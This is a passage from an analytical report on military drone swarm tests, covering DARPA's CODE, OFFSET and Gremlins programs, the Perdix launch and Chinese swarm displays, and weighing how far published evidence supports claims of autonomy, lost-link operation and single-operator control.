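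In the second phase, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon tested competing versions on RQ-23 TigerSharks, which are small propeller aircraft, in two main test events each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lockheed Martin's share for the phase was $7.4 million. The contractors wrote detailed test plans for every required capability. In a typical scenario, an aircraft followed loaded waypoints, avoided obstacles, circled a point of interest to gather information, and then encountered a simulated jammer.

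Scheidt and colleagues concluded that the phase had demonstrated the capabilities needed to operate effectively without communications or satellite navigation. Ledé made a more modest claim in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), saying the flights had exceeded their objectives "to stand up the infrastructure" and showed promising progress toward the capabilities CODE envisioned. Ledé's account is more convincing because he had less reason than most to understate the result, and because DARPA had planned to fly only one or two real aircraft at a time, too few to test much teamwork.

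Scheidt and colleagues describe only one difficulty in any detail. Operating systems and settings changed so quickly that the program struggled until the end of the phase to keep firewalls and ports consistent. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software. Flight data had given some insight into how the two versions compared, but DARPA did not publish the comparison when it announced its choice.

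The Yuma flights came much closer to CODE's intended use. DARPA reported in *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) that a mission commander gave objectives to a group of real and virtual aircraft, which searched for, located and engaged targets behind simulated air defenses. Scott Wierzbanowski, who had taken over as program manager, said that communications and satellite navigation were denied "for extended periods".

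DARPA did not say how long those periods were. With a good inertial system, an aircraft's position estimate would be off by roughly 300 meters after ten minutes and several kilometers after two hours. The smaller error would matter little to an aircraft searching for a launcher with a wide-angle camera, but the larger one could put it in the wrong valley. The simulated drift may also have been faster or slower than that of a good inertial system.

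The final demonstration in February 2019 used six TigerSharks. The test team switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures during four runs. DARPA counted up to 14 virtual aircraft, while Johns Hopkins APL reported 24 synthetic team members for what appears to be the same event. APL may have used the figure from the 2018 series, or the two may have counted different things. The virtual aircraft ran the actual CODE software, at least in the 2017 tests, so they add to the evidence on how it coordinates a larger group. They don't show how many real aircraft can fly and communicate together.

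### What the flights leave open

DARPA reported that the aircraft "successfully carried out mission objectives" in the final demonstration. Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published a success rate, a list of failures or the standard for success at any stage. The test network recorded each aircraft's commands, state and position relative to the jammers. Anyone with these records could have calculated how often the group missed a target, sent two aircraft to the same one or lost an aircraft to a simulated missile.

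Even if all four runs succeeded, they would not show that the software is reliable, because a group that completed its mission only half the time would still succeed four times in a row about once in 16 attempts. The 2018 series lasted three weeks and probably included many more runs, but DARPA didn't say how many. Scheidt and colleagues argue that statistics alone would not be enough anyway, because an enemy would study the software's behavior and look for responses that such tests would miss.

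Each TigerShark also had only about one-tenth of the speed and performance of the planned aircraft, according to DARPA, which said it had scaled the simulated threats to match. If DARPA did this by shrinking distances tenfold, the timing would stay the same. For example, a jet flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour crosses a 200-kilometer threat zone in 12 minutes, the same time a test aircraft flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes to cross a 20-kilometer zone.

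Turning doesn't scale in the same way. At the same angle of bank, an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed, so the jet needs 100 times as much room to turn as the surrogate but has only ten times as much. A TigerShark could therefore swerve around a radar that appears in front of it, while a jet would enter the radar's range before it could turn away. The jet could narrow this gap by turning as steeply as it can, but it probably couldn't close it. A surrogate's success at avoiding unexpected threats is therefore weaker evidence of how a jet would perform than its success at dividing up targets.

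The tests also provide little evidence of how much CODE would reduce staffing. Wierzbanowski said that one operator could command several aircraft, whereas current procedures needed at least one operator per aircraft. In the 2017 tests, a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander watched over the TigerSharks, other operators ran the CODE software, and a test conductor and a network operator directed the event. Most of them were there for safety or to run the test, but their presence makes it hard to judge whether one person could have managed alone. DARPA did not report the commander's workload during the flights.

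### What "mission plan intent" covered

According to DARPA's 2018 announcement, the mission commander supervised the aircraft at first, but when the simulated jamming degraded or denied communications, the aircraft "retained mission plan intent to accomplish mission objectives without live human direction".

DARPA did not define the phrase, but other accounts show some of what the aircraft carried on board. In 2017 the CODE computer held the software and waypoints for the routes in and out. During a mission it would also have held the commander's latest objectives, the group's division of tasks and the mission rules. The budget document's "prioritized" reassignment of targets implies that the aircraft also carried some ranking of them. With that information, a group can drop the original plan and make a new one for the same objectives, which was an advance on the fixed fallback that CODE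 replaced.

Suppose a commander sends four aircraft to destroy a missile battery so that bombers can pass safely at 03:00, and the link fails. If the battery has moved ten kilometers, aircraft that follow only the original plan would attack an empty field, while aircraft that also know the objective would search the area and attack the battery in its new position. DARPA's description of the Yuma tests suggests that the aircraft could do at least this much. But if they are delayed and find the battery at 04:00, after the bombers have passed, the attack no longer serves its purpose. They would turn back only if someone had loaded the deadline into their software as a rule.

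None of the published tests includes a case like this, in which achieving the objective would have defeated its purpose. The unexpected events were new threats and targets. The software was not given their locations in advance, but its developers knew they would appear and had written behaviors for them. Scheidt and colleagues set a more demanding standard. They define a system as autonomous only if it must at some point devise and carry out a course of action that satisfies the commander's intent, without human help and in circumstances nobody anticipated. The Yuma flights may have met that standard, but DARPA has not described a run that shows it.

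"Mission plan intent" is best understood as the objectives, priorities and rules stored on board when the link failed. DARPA has not said how the aircraft weighed one objective against another, who chose the weights, whether an objective expired after a certain time, or what happened if two groups out of contact with each other made conflicting plans, all of which would matter to a commander.

### Attacks that nobody could approve

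The announcement is least clear about weapons. DARPA reported that the group engaged both planned and "pop-up" targets in scenarios without communications. If a target appeared after the link failed, the commander could not have seen it or approved an attack on it. The simplest interpretation is that the mission rules allowed the aircraft to attack some types of target without the commander's approval. But the commander may have regained contact between periods of jamming, or the aircraft may have been able to attack pop-up targets only while a slow link remained.

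CODE's other public materials are ambiguous too. In the 2016 video, the commander approved every strike. Scharre describes another video, in which two teams fly toward a missile site that a person has chosen. When an important target appears on the way, one team diverts to attack it without asking permission. The commander is supervising and could intervene, but if the link failed, the same rule would allow the attack with no one supervising.

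DARPA's program page describes aircraft that engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement" but doesn't specify who applies the rules. Under the technical specification, developers were to send the commander enough information to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Scharre points out, that wording comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Under that directive, an armed CODE aircraft that attacked pop-up targets on its own would have been an autonomous weapon requiring senior officials' approval.

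Tousley told Scharre that the answer would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in an intense war against a strong opponent. DARPA's task was to show what was technically possible, and others would decide how to use it. He also insisted that the "final decision is with humans, period", though he seems to have meant that a person would direct the mission without necessarily approving each target. He acknowledged that a swarm could attack the wrong target, and said his greatest worry was whether anyone could test such systems well enough to trust them.

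Because the weapons and most of the targets at Yuma were simulated, testers could have examined this question safely. Scheidt and colleagues expected the third phase to model a wider range of neutral forces as well as hostile ones, so the system could presumably have recorded any attack on a neutral vehicle. DARPA has not published the number of attacks that nobody had approved or the number that hit the wrong target, and an outsider would need both to evaluate the rules.

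### The Navy and the Avenger

When the program ended in 2019, DARPA handed CODE to the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the Navy's aircraft. The government owned the software, so any service could use it without depending on Raytheon. By then the Navy had built a repository of the algorithms and a laboratory for testing them. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the command's aircraft division, said that if the Army wanted CODE, the Navy could supply both the software and an open development environment with the security arrangements already in place.

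Government ownership made it easier for another manufacturer to try the software. On October 28, 2020, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI) flew its jet-powered Avenger under CODE's control for more than two hours without the usual pilot input, according to GA-ASI (2020). The company used the Avenger as a stand-in for Skyborg, an Air Force project to develop autonomy for uncrewed jets that would fly with crewed fighters.

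CODE's earlier tests had concentrated on ground targets, so for this flight the company wrote new behaviors that let up to six aircraft search together for other aircraft. The demonstration used one real aircraft and five virtual ones. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and the software coordinated the search. The company also wrote programs that sent the operator's orders to the aircraft in the message format of Link 16, the standard military datalink. It kept the mission software separate from the systems that control flight.

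The Avenger demonstration supports Ledé's claim that CODE could be moved to other aircraft, including one much faster than a TigerShark. Five of the six aircraft were simulated, so it is weaker evidence about teamwork in the air than the Yuma flights. GA-ASI did not report any jamming, real or simulated, or any loss of contact with the operator, and it did not say how many of the target aircraft the group found.

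## Field experiments in DARPA's OFFSET and Gremlins programs

CODE never flew more than six real aircraft at once. DARPA tested much larger groups in OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which sent swarms of small air and ground robots into mock towns at military training sites. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that one person commands as a unit and whose members coordinate among themselves. Another DARPA program, Gremlins, worked on getting small aircraft close to enemy defenses and back by launching them from a cargo plane and catching them in flight.

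### From 50 robots to 250

DARPA's OFFSET program aimed for a swarm of 250 robots that would help a small ground unit seize about eight city blocks over four to six hours, according to *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (Chung, 2021), a briefing by the program's manager. DARPA planned six field experiments to work toward this mission in steps. *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (DARPA, 2020) describes two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, that built complete swarm systems. Smaller contractors added specialized technology.

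Most of the published detail concerns Raytheon BBN's swarm. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives the number of vehicles the swarm used at three of the experiments.

| Place and date | Mission | Planned swarm | Raytheon team's real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Roberts, October 2018 | Isolate a building | 50 | Not given |
| Fort Benning, June 2019 | Isolate a building | 50 | Not given |
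| Camp Shelby, December 2019 | Urban raid | 100 | Up to 55 aircraft and 30 ground robots |
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord, August 2020 | Urban raid | 100 | Up to 50 aircraft and 60 ground robots |
| Camp Shelby, January 2021 | Seize key terrain | 250 | Canceled |
| Fort Campbell, November 2021 | Seize key terrain | 250 | Up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots |

In runs of up to 30 minutes at Fort Benning, the teams had to find and isolate a mock city hall, secure an object inside and then hold the building (DARPA, 2019). In the raid at Camp Shelby, some groups of robots often watched the surroundings while others did the main task (DARPA, 2020).

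The Raytheon team meant to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final experiment but had 183, according to Brown and Adams (2023) in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. The longest shift lasted three and a half hours. Launching even that many vehicles was difficult because DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. Satellite positioning could be off by up to five meters, so the vehicles had to stand well apart. Brown and Adams calculated that the area they expected to use would hold 206 vehicles at safe distances, but the team wanted room for 240.

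### How one commander directed the swarm

The Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, like a sand table. Most orders came from a prewritten mission plan, which grouped tactics into phases that the commander started one at a time. The commander could also give new orders by pointing at a building or drawing an area. Smart Information Flow Technologies, where Miller had developed his playbook, built the interface, and its tactics worked like his plays.

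The team used building surveillance more than any other tactic. The commander selected a building, and a central computer called the dispatcher assigned the nearest free aircraft with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each aircraft climbed to between 25 and 50 meters and planned its own route. Near the building it descended, sometimes to within five meters of the ground, searched for information, and then returned to where it had started. Commanders could also choose particular vehicles or a group, but this took longer.

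DARPA used markers printed with square codes to stand for enemy fighters, explosives, civilians and clues. The robots' cameras could read the codes easily, so the robots did not have to recognize real people or weapons. Some markers also had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralize" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

Giving orders to groups is what makes such large numbers manageable. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a paper on Northrop Grumman's swarm, cite a formula called fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle:

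fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new orders. Suppose an order takes ten seconds and covers five aircraft, which then work for ten minutes. One operator could keep 61 groups busy, or 305 aircraft. If enemy markers stop each group after two minutes, the number falls to 13 groups, or 65 aircraft. An operator who can manage a swarm on an empty range may therefore be overwhelmed when the enemy is active.

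### A shift with 91 robots

The best-documented run took place on November 16, 2021, with DARPA's guests watching. The Raytheon team set out 81 aircraft and 10 ground robots, planning to send them all out at once and keep as many as possible moving for the first half hour. This made the run a better test of managing vehicle traffic than of carrying out the mission. In 35 minutes, 74 of the 91 vehicles left the launch area, many of them more than once, and the other 17 stayed idle. Adams and colleagues note that real vehicles sometimes failed to carry out assigned tactics, while simulated vehicles always carried them out.

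The vehicles got in one another's way from the first minute. An aircraft was blocked when its software could find no clear route. It then hovered and kept searching until a route opened or its battery ran so low that it had to return home. The commander could "nudge" a blocked aircraft to a slightly different height. In the first hour, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, including 195 that lasted less than 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer than a minute.

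DARPA's markers stopped many of the vehicles soon after they set off. By the fifteenth minute, most of the aircraft were back at the launch area because they had been neutralized, had finished their tasks or were low on power. A person then walked among them with a Bluetooth device to revive them, and team members changed the batteries.

Brown and Adams later ran the same plan 20 times in their simulator, leaving out the markers. Blockages began at similar times in the simulation and the real run (correlation 0.82). But the simulated aircraft crowded around one heavily defended building. The real aircraft had no blockages there because the markers had neutralized them. The simulator was useful for planning a launch, but it could not predict how far the swarm would get against an enemy.

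In their earlier simulations, parking the aircraft four or five meters apart reduced the time they spent blocked. Launching in two waves usually helped too, but adding more waves sometimes made congestion worse because aircraft were taking off while others returned.

### Whether one person could keep up

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level. They reported 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

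Overload was more common on the visitors' day, at 16% of estimates in the first 35 minutes. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came shortly afterward, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, neutralized or in need of new batteries. Jamming would make that job harder, since a jammed vehicle cannot report its condition.

The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!", but its evidence supports a narrower claim. The two commanders had helped develop the system and worked on it for four years. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, so it reached 100 only when simulated vehicles were included. Simulated aircraft were easier to manage because they did not block real ones. In the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones, the two commanders worked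 together.

Other reports describe one operator controlling more real vehicles. Raytheon reported 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles, according to Defense Mirror's *Raytheon Swarming Tech Enables One Person to Operate Over a Hundred Drones* (2022). Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, with Northrop Grumman's system.

The workload estimates also have errors that could make them too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. One commander had rated vision as the largest part of the job. A fixed average cannot show a sudden rise, so the estimates may miss some overload. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which seems to have made the commander's physical workload look higher than it was on the visitors' day.

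The estimates also cover only one of the jobs involved. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, others changed batteries, and another team member set up the dispatcher. Oregon State University, where Adams works, suggested uses such as firefighting and package delivery, but these would also require most of those people, or machines to replace them.

### When the robots lost contact

The Raytheon team assumed that the commander would be near the fighting and have a reliable link to it. The robots' own links were less reliable. They communicated over an LTE network, the technology used by 4G phones, and each needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so buildings and trees occasionally cut some of them off.

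Brown and Adams write that the system had to tolerate these interruptions but do not describe a separate lost-link procedure. The robots' ordinary rules probably covered most cases. Each robot planned its route on board, so one that already had a task could presumably continue it. Aircraft flew home when they finished or their batteries ran low. Ground robots waited in place for another assignment, so one that finished behind a building might wait for an order that could not reach it.

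The dispatcher assigned every task, so a robot that lost contact with it could not get a new one. The robots also shared their positions through the dispatcher, so two aircraft a few meters apart could lose track of each other if either lost its link. Taranta and colleagues say the Raytheon team had identified this collision risk as a major concern.

Northrop Grumman used a mesh network, which lets robots communicate directly, so two robots behind the same building could still exchange positions even if neither could reach the base. This should suit a jammed group better, but the published comparison comes from the company that built the network. During the last days at Fort Campbell, DARPA had both swarms operate at once in separate halves of the town. These shifts might have allowed a comparison, but Brown and Adams left them out of their analysis because the shared logs made it hard to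 tell the two teams' vehicles apart.

The worst communications problems came on November 17, in winds gusting to 28 miles an hour. The Raytheon team planned to deploy 118 real vehicles in a two-hour shift, but its LTE network had problems for the first hour and a half. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle. The first order, a test flight for two aircraft, went out 38 minutes into the shift. A single network failure could therefore stop the whole swarm, even though each vehicle could navigate on its own.

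The logs contain little about what happened to individual robots out of contact, because the system did not record data from vehicles whose signals it could not receive. CODE's testers did record what each aircraft did during jamming, but the jamming was simulated.

### Gremlins and the mid-air catch

Small aircraft need a way to reach a distant battlefield, and in the Mosaic Warfare games larger platforms often carried them there. In the Gremlins program, DARPA tried to build such a transport system. A C-130 cargo plane would release up to four X-61A aircraft outside the range of enemy defenses and collect them after their mission. DARPA wanted to recover four within 30 minutes and have them ready to fly again within 24 hours.

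To catch an X-61A, the C-130 trails a cable with a bullet-shaped docking device on the end. The X-61A flies in formation behind the C-130, connects to the device and folds its wings. The cable then pulls it to a mechanical arm, which lifts it into the cargo bay.

The X-61A's first free flight, in November 2019, lasted more than 90 minutes. The aircraft crashed at the end because a parachute fitted for the test did not open, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test*. In July 2020 an X-61A held formation 125 feet (38 meters) from a C-130. DARPA put off the first catch to reduce risk, and planned to recover one aircraft, then two in one flight, and four by the end of the year (DARPA, 2020).

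The next tests began on October 28, 2020. Three aircraft each flew for more than two hours, and the team tried nine times to connect them to the docking device. DARPA (2020) reported that all nine attempts missed by inches because the aircraft and the device moved more relative to each other than the team had expected. All three landed safely by parachute.

In October 2021 the team made four more flights, each with one aircraft. The first aircraft had an electrical failure and crashed when its parachute did not open in time. The second flew in formation, but the contractor, Dynetics, had it parachute down as a precaution, according to Aerospace America. The third docked successfully on October 29. Crews prepared it to fly again within 24 working hours, according to DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021). On October 31 it failed to dock and landed by parachute.

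The program had caught one aircraft and had only three left. A DARPA spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that three would be enough to prove mathematically that the system could recover four in 30 minutes. Timing a few catches could show whether four would fit into half an hour, but not how often all four would succeed. If each aircraft had an independent 80% chance of being caught, the C-130 would recover all four only 41% of the time.

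None of these flights tested collaboration among the X-61As, although DARPA intended them to work as a swarm. In the formation flights, one X-61A flew with its C-130. Dynetics planned to recover several aircraft in one flight before testing sensors and the datalink that would send sensor data to the C-130. Aerospace America also reported that the test program had no plans to add artificial intelligence to the flight computers. The accounts of the flights mention no jamming or lost links, so the program provides no evidence about how a group would behave without communications.

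### What outsiders can learn from each record

DARPA was more open about failures in Gremlins than in CODE. It counted the failed attempts and acknowledged the destroyed aircraft, so the results are easy to compare with the goal. But its announcements give only a general cause for the nine misses. They omit how far the docking device swung and how quickly the aircraft could correct for it, which an engineer building a similar system would need to know.

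The OFFSET papers are far more useful to other engineers. They give the spacing between aircraft, when blockages occurred, when commanders became overloaded, and the effects of a network restart. The researchers had an interest in the swarm's success, but they also published numbers that weaken their headline claim. The main gap is in mission results, since the papers give much more detail on how many robots moved than on how often a swarm found and secured its target.

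### What followed

After the Fort Campbell experiment, the Raytheon team was due to demonstrate its swarm at the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment in 2022. Northrop Grumman and the government maintained the other system's software. Chung had already called for further work, including robots better able to move through cities, ways to recharge and recover a swarm, and defenses against other swarms. People had recharged the swarm by hand at Fort Campbell.

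The future of Gremlins was less certain. After the 2021 catch, its program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Calhoun, said the team would analyze the data and decide what to do next. Dynetics wanted to change the navigation software and attempt four recoveries in early 2022, if a test range was available. The public record still seems to contain only the one catch.

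## Perdix and Chinese swarm displays as evidence of autonomy

The swarms that most people have seen on television are much less thoroughly documented than OFFSET's, whose researchers published how many of their vehicles never left the launch area. Since 2016 the Pentagon, a Chinese state company and a Chinese military university have shown flights of 67 to 200 small aircraft, mainly through press releases, news reports and short videos. Officials in both countries presented the flights as examples of autonomy, but on video a swarm that coordinates itself can look just like one that follows a script or takes orders from a computer on the ground.

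### Three kinds of control that look alike

In scripted flight, engineers plan each aircraft's route before take-off, with a time for every point along it. The aircraft follow their routes by satellite navigation and exchange no information. Quadcopter light shows usually work this way. The Chinese company EHang flew 1,000 quadcopters in early 2017, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute notes that a drone unable to reach its programmed position landed automatically. Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now* interpreted this as a claim that the swarm could repair itself. But an automatic landing is only a contingency plan for one drone, and the others need not react to it.

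A ground computer can control a swarm by collecting every aircraft's position, calculating what each should do next, and continually sending orders. Aircraft that coordinate onboard each work out their own part from what their neighbors transmit, as in the auction algorithms. Either method can make a hundred aircraft gather, split into groups and circle a target. Testers can tell the two apart by changing something during the flight.

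| Change during the flight | Scripted flight | Control from the ground | Onboard coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some aircraft | Gaps stay open | The ground computer sends others to fill them | The others fill them on their own |
| Cut the ground link | No effect | The aircraft stop adapting and fall back on contingency plans | The aircraft keep adapting |
| Add a task nobody planned | No aircraft takes it | An aircraft takes it if the link works | An aircraft takes it if one of them detects it |

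No single change to a demonstration is enough to show autonomy. A scripted swarm keeps flying after testers cut the ground link, because it never used the link. Testers would have to cut the link, then remove some aircraft, and then create a task that the remaining aircraft must detect with their own sensors. Someone outside the project should choose which aircraft to remove, since engineers who know that number 40 will drop out can script a substitute. There are more than 87 million ways to pick five aircraft from a swarm of 103, too many to script one by one.

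Testers could also block the radio links between the aircraft. If the swarm performed just as well without them, the aircraft were probably not coordinating by radio.

A swarm could pass all these tests and still not meet stricter definitions of autonomy. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the US research organization CNA, Ilachinski (2017) reserves the word for systems that can respond to the unanticipated, much as Scheidt and colleagues did. A swarm that closes gaps by a rule written in advance coordinates on board, but under this definition it may be automated rather than autonomous. Ilachinski also notes that existing military testing is limited to "closed, scripted environments", which cannot show much about how a system handles the unexpected.

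### Perdix over China Lake

In January 2017 the Department of Defense announced that three F/A-18 fighters had released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, the previous October. The fighters ejected the drones from their flare dispensers at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. A Perdix weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of 30 centimeters. MIT students designed it, and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use.

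The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which adapts existing technology to new military uses, ran the Perdix project. Its director, William Roper, said that the drones were not pre-programmed individuals but "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making". He said that because every Perdix communicated with every other, the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left. The department said the swarm had demonstrated collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing.

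Roper gave a more concrete description on 60 Minutes. In a transcript of the segment, *Military Drones*, he and the reporter David Martin watch eight drones on a computer screen after the team has ordered them to fly down a road. The drones divide the road among themselves by radioing their positions and actions to one another, many times a second at first, until they reach what Roper calls "a good enough solution". This resembles the auction algorithms, which also accept a quick allocation instead of the best possible one, but Roper did not name the method or a score function.

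According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, operators call plays, such as surveilling a field, and the drones decide how best to run them but cannot change them. The office presented this limit as an advantage because it lets operators predict what the swarm will do. It also means that a swarm out of contact could at most finish its current play, whereas DARPA described CODE's aircraft as replanning to meet the commander's objectives. A Perdix flies for only a little over 20 minutes, so it would not be out of contact for long anyway.

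The released footage shows much less than Roper described. DVIDS, the military's archive, lists it as three and a half minutes of B-roll in *Perdix Swarm Demo Oct. 2016* (2017). The drones fly together in a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs*. Kelsey Atherton's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, in Popular Science, describes them moving to a series of waypoints set by a human controller. Any of the three kinds of control could produce all of these movements.

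A timed script is nevertheless unlikely. The drones were dropped from fast jets, so nobody could know exactly where each would start. Wind would also throw off their timing. The fact sheet gives their airspeed as roughly 40 to 60 knots, so in a 15-knot wind a drone would cover the ground at 25 to 45 knots flying upwind and 55 to 75 knots flying downwind. Drones following a fixed timetable around a circle would soon be early or late. A script would be easier in calm air.

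Control from the ground is harder to rule out. If each of 103 drones sent a 100-byte position report ten times a second, the total would be about 0.8 megabits a second, which ordinary Wi-Fi can carry. The ground team could follow the drones on a screen, so it was receiving data from them. The main evidence against ground control is therefore Roper's account of how the drones communicate with each other. His account is specific and plausible, but he was promoting the project.

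None of the public accounts describes a test that would settle the question. "Self-healing" implies that some drones dropped out and others took their places, but the department did not say how many dropped out or how quickly they were replaced. If batteries ran out at different times, the flight logs should show whether the remaining drones closed the gaps. Martin reported that Roper was already confident that Perdix had passed while "reams of data" still awaited analysis. The office does not seem to have published the results.

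Atherton wrote only that the swarm could "presumably" still fly to preset objectives after losing the ground link. Nobody reported cutting the link or described a task that the drones had found for themselves.

The Perdix test is better evidence that the launch worked than that the drones were autonomous. NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake* (2017) describes a ten-person CBS crew that filmed there for six days, so a failed launch would have been difficult to hide. Roper said on the program that inviting the cameras had first struck him as "a horrible idea" because he did not want to fail in front of them. The accounts still disagree on some details. The Navy dates the test to October 25 and the military's video archive to October 26, and someone on the program counts 104 drones in the air, one more than the official total.

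### China's record flights

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned supplier to the Chinese military, soon announced larger numbers. Wei and Ma (2017) report in *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, that CETC disclosed a flight of 67 fixed-wing aircraft at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017. Ma reports in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, a later article in the same newspaper, that the count had reached 200 by the end of 2017.

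Both sides chose comparisons that favored them. A Navy engineer said the Perdix flight was more than three times as large as any other known swarm launch. But Wei and Ma credit the US Navy with flying 50 fixed-wing aircraft together in 2015, which would make the Perdix flight about twice as large.

CETC said the 119 aircraft launched in quick succession, assembled in the air and split into groups that surrounded several targets in formation. Chen, in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record*, noted that the state news agency gave neither a place nor a date for the flight. Feng (2017), in the Financial Times report *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, wrote that footage showed huge rubber bands launching the aircraft one at a time over unidentified mountains.

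CETC's videos also mixed real and invented scenes. In one from the 2016 airshow, the swarm hunts down an enemy missile launcher in a city and dives into it. Popular Science reported that this sequence was computer-generated and that the real aircraft were unarmed.

The state press did report some failures. In People's Daily's *电科集团专家详解编队* (2017), project leader Zhao Yanjie said that aircraft in early trials had gone out of control and fallen into valleys and reservoirs, and that colleagues had risked their lives to retrieve them for the data. He told this as a story of dedication and gave no numbers. His account still makes the flights more believable, because a team only staging a film would have less need to recover data from wrecks.

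The best technical argument for taking the flights seriously comes from Fu Qianshao, a Chinese air force specialist quoted by Wei and Ma. Quadcopters can hover, he said, so each can follow a preset route without contact with the others. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving to stay up, so each must know its neighbors' positions and headings and adjust to avoid a collision. He concluded that they must be able to communicate.

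The wind calculation for Perdix supports him, since small fixed-wing aircraft struggle to keep to a timetable. But his conclusion is too strong, because engineers could put the groups at different heights, leave wide gaps and fly on a calm day. If the aircraft do communicate, they may do so through a computer on the ground. According to Wei and Ma, the 50 American aircraft in 2015 flew under one ground station, though they also shared information over their own network.

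Fu did not claim that the problem was solved. He said a practical swarm must split up to pass obstacles and then rejoin, change formation when members join or leave, and reorganize when its targets or the threats change. He said it must also work out how to complete the mission with the fewest losses. These requirements are close to the tests in the table, and CETC did not report that its 119 aircraft had met any of them.

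CETC later organized a contest that would have tested autonomy much better than its own displays. Ma reported that entrants' aircraft had to fly from take-off to landing without human intervention or satellite positioning. In one event, a formation had to pass through four randomly placed gates, which a script could not cover because nobody knew their positions in advance. Formations scored more for flying faster, closer together and with more aircraft. In another event, the aircraft had to search an area for real and fake targets and strike the real ones, losing points for hitting a fake. Ma wrote before the contest, when several dozen teams had entered, so the article contains no results.

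### The truck-launched swarm of 2020

In September 2020 a CETC subsidiary tested loitering munitions, the class of weapon that includes Harpy. It launched them from helicopters and from a light military truck with 48 tubes, according to The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*. Janes reported that the footage CETC released on October 13 showed a small swarm and a simulated attack on a mock target. It also cited a Chinese magazine's prediction that the system would soon enter service.

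This film contains clearer evidence of human control than the earlier ones. Troops on the ground pick the targets on a tablet, according to Tangermann's *Brutal Chinese Weapon Launches Swarm of Explosive Suicide Drones*, and Janes noted that the aircraft sent images back to an operator. The ground link was therefore in use at the point in the mission when losing it would matter most.

CETC claimed that each drone carries a "multifunction processing unit for swarm intelligence", meant to handle mission planning, decisions, target recognition and networking, according to Asian Military Review's *PLA Mass Drone Launcher*. Once a soldier had chosen the targets, drones with such a unit might divide them up on their own, but the film would look the same if a ground computer had assigned each drone its target.

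A later Chinese launcher gives some reason for caution about how autonomous the 2020 aircraft were. The War Zone's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China's Big Arms Expo* pointed to a mast on the vehicle and argued that its drones could not receive new targets in flight without a line-of-sight link. That launcher had 18 tubes and carried different drones, so the 2020 aircraft may have been more independent.

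### One soldier and 200 drones

In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles (DroneXL, 2026). The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology ran the test. According to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, which cites the South China Morning Post, each vehicle can launch 48 drones, and an "intelligent algorithm" lets the drones keep cooperating after they lose contact with the operator.

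DroneXL called the test a technical milestone that American systems had not publicly matched. It may be right about the number of aircraft. The closest American figure in OFFSET was 174 vehicles under one user, more than half of them ground robots. But if all 200 drones fly as one group on a single order, the operator's job may be easier than directing ten aircraft on ten separate tasks. Crews presumably also had to drive the launch vehicles, load them and launch the drones.

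The claim about lost contact would be the most important, but no published data support it. Accounts of the broadcast do not say how long the link was down, whether any drone failed in that time, or whether the drones faced anything new. If they only continued on their routes, a script could have produced the same behavior. The broadcasters could have made a much stronger case by cutting the link, disabling 20 drones chosen by an outsider, and showing how the other 180 divided the work.

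### What a published experiment adds

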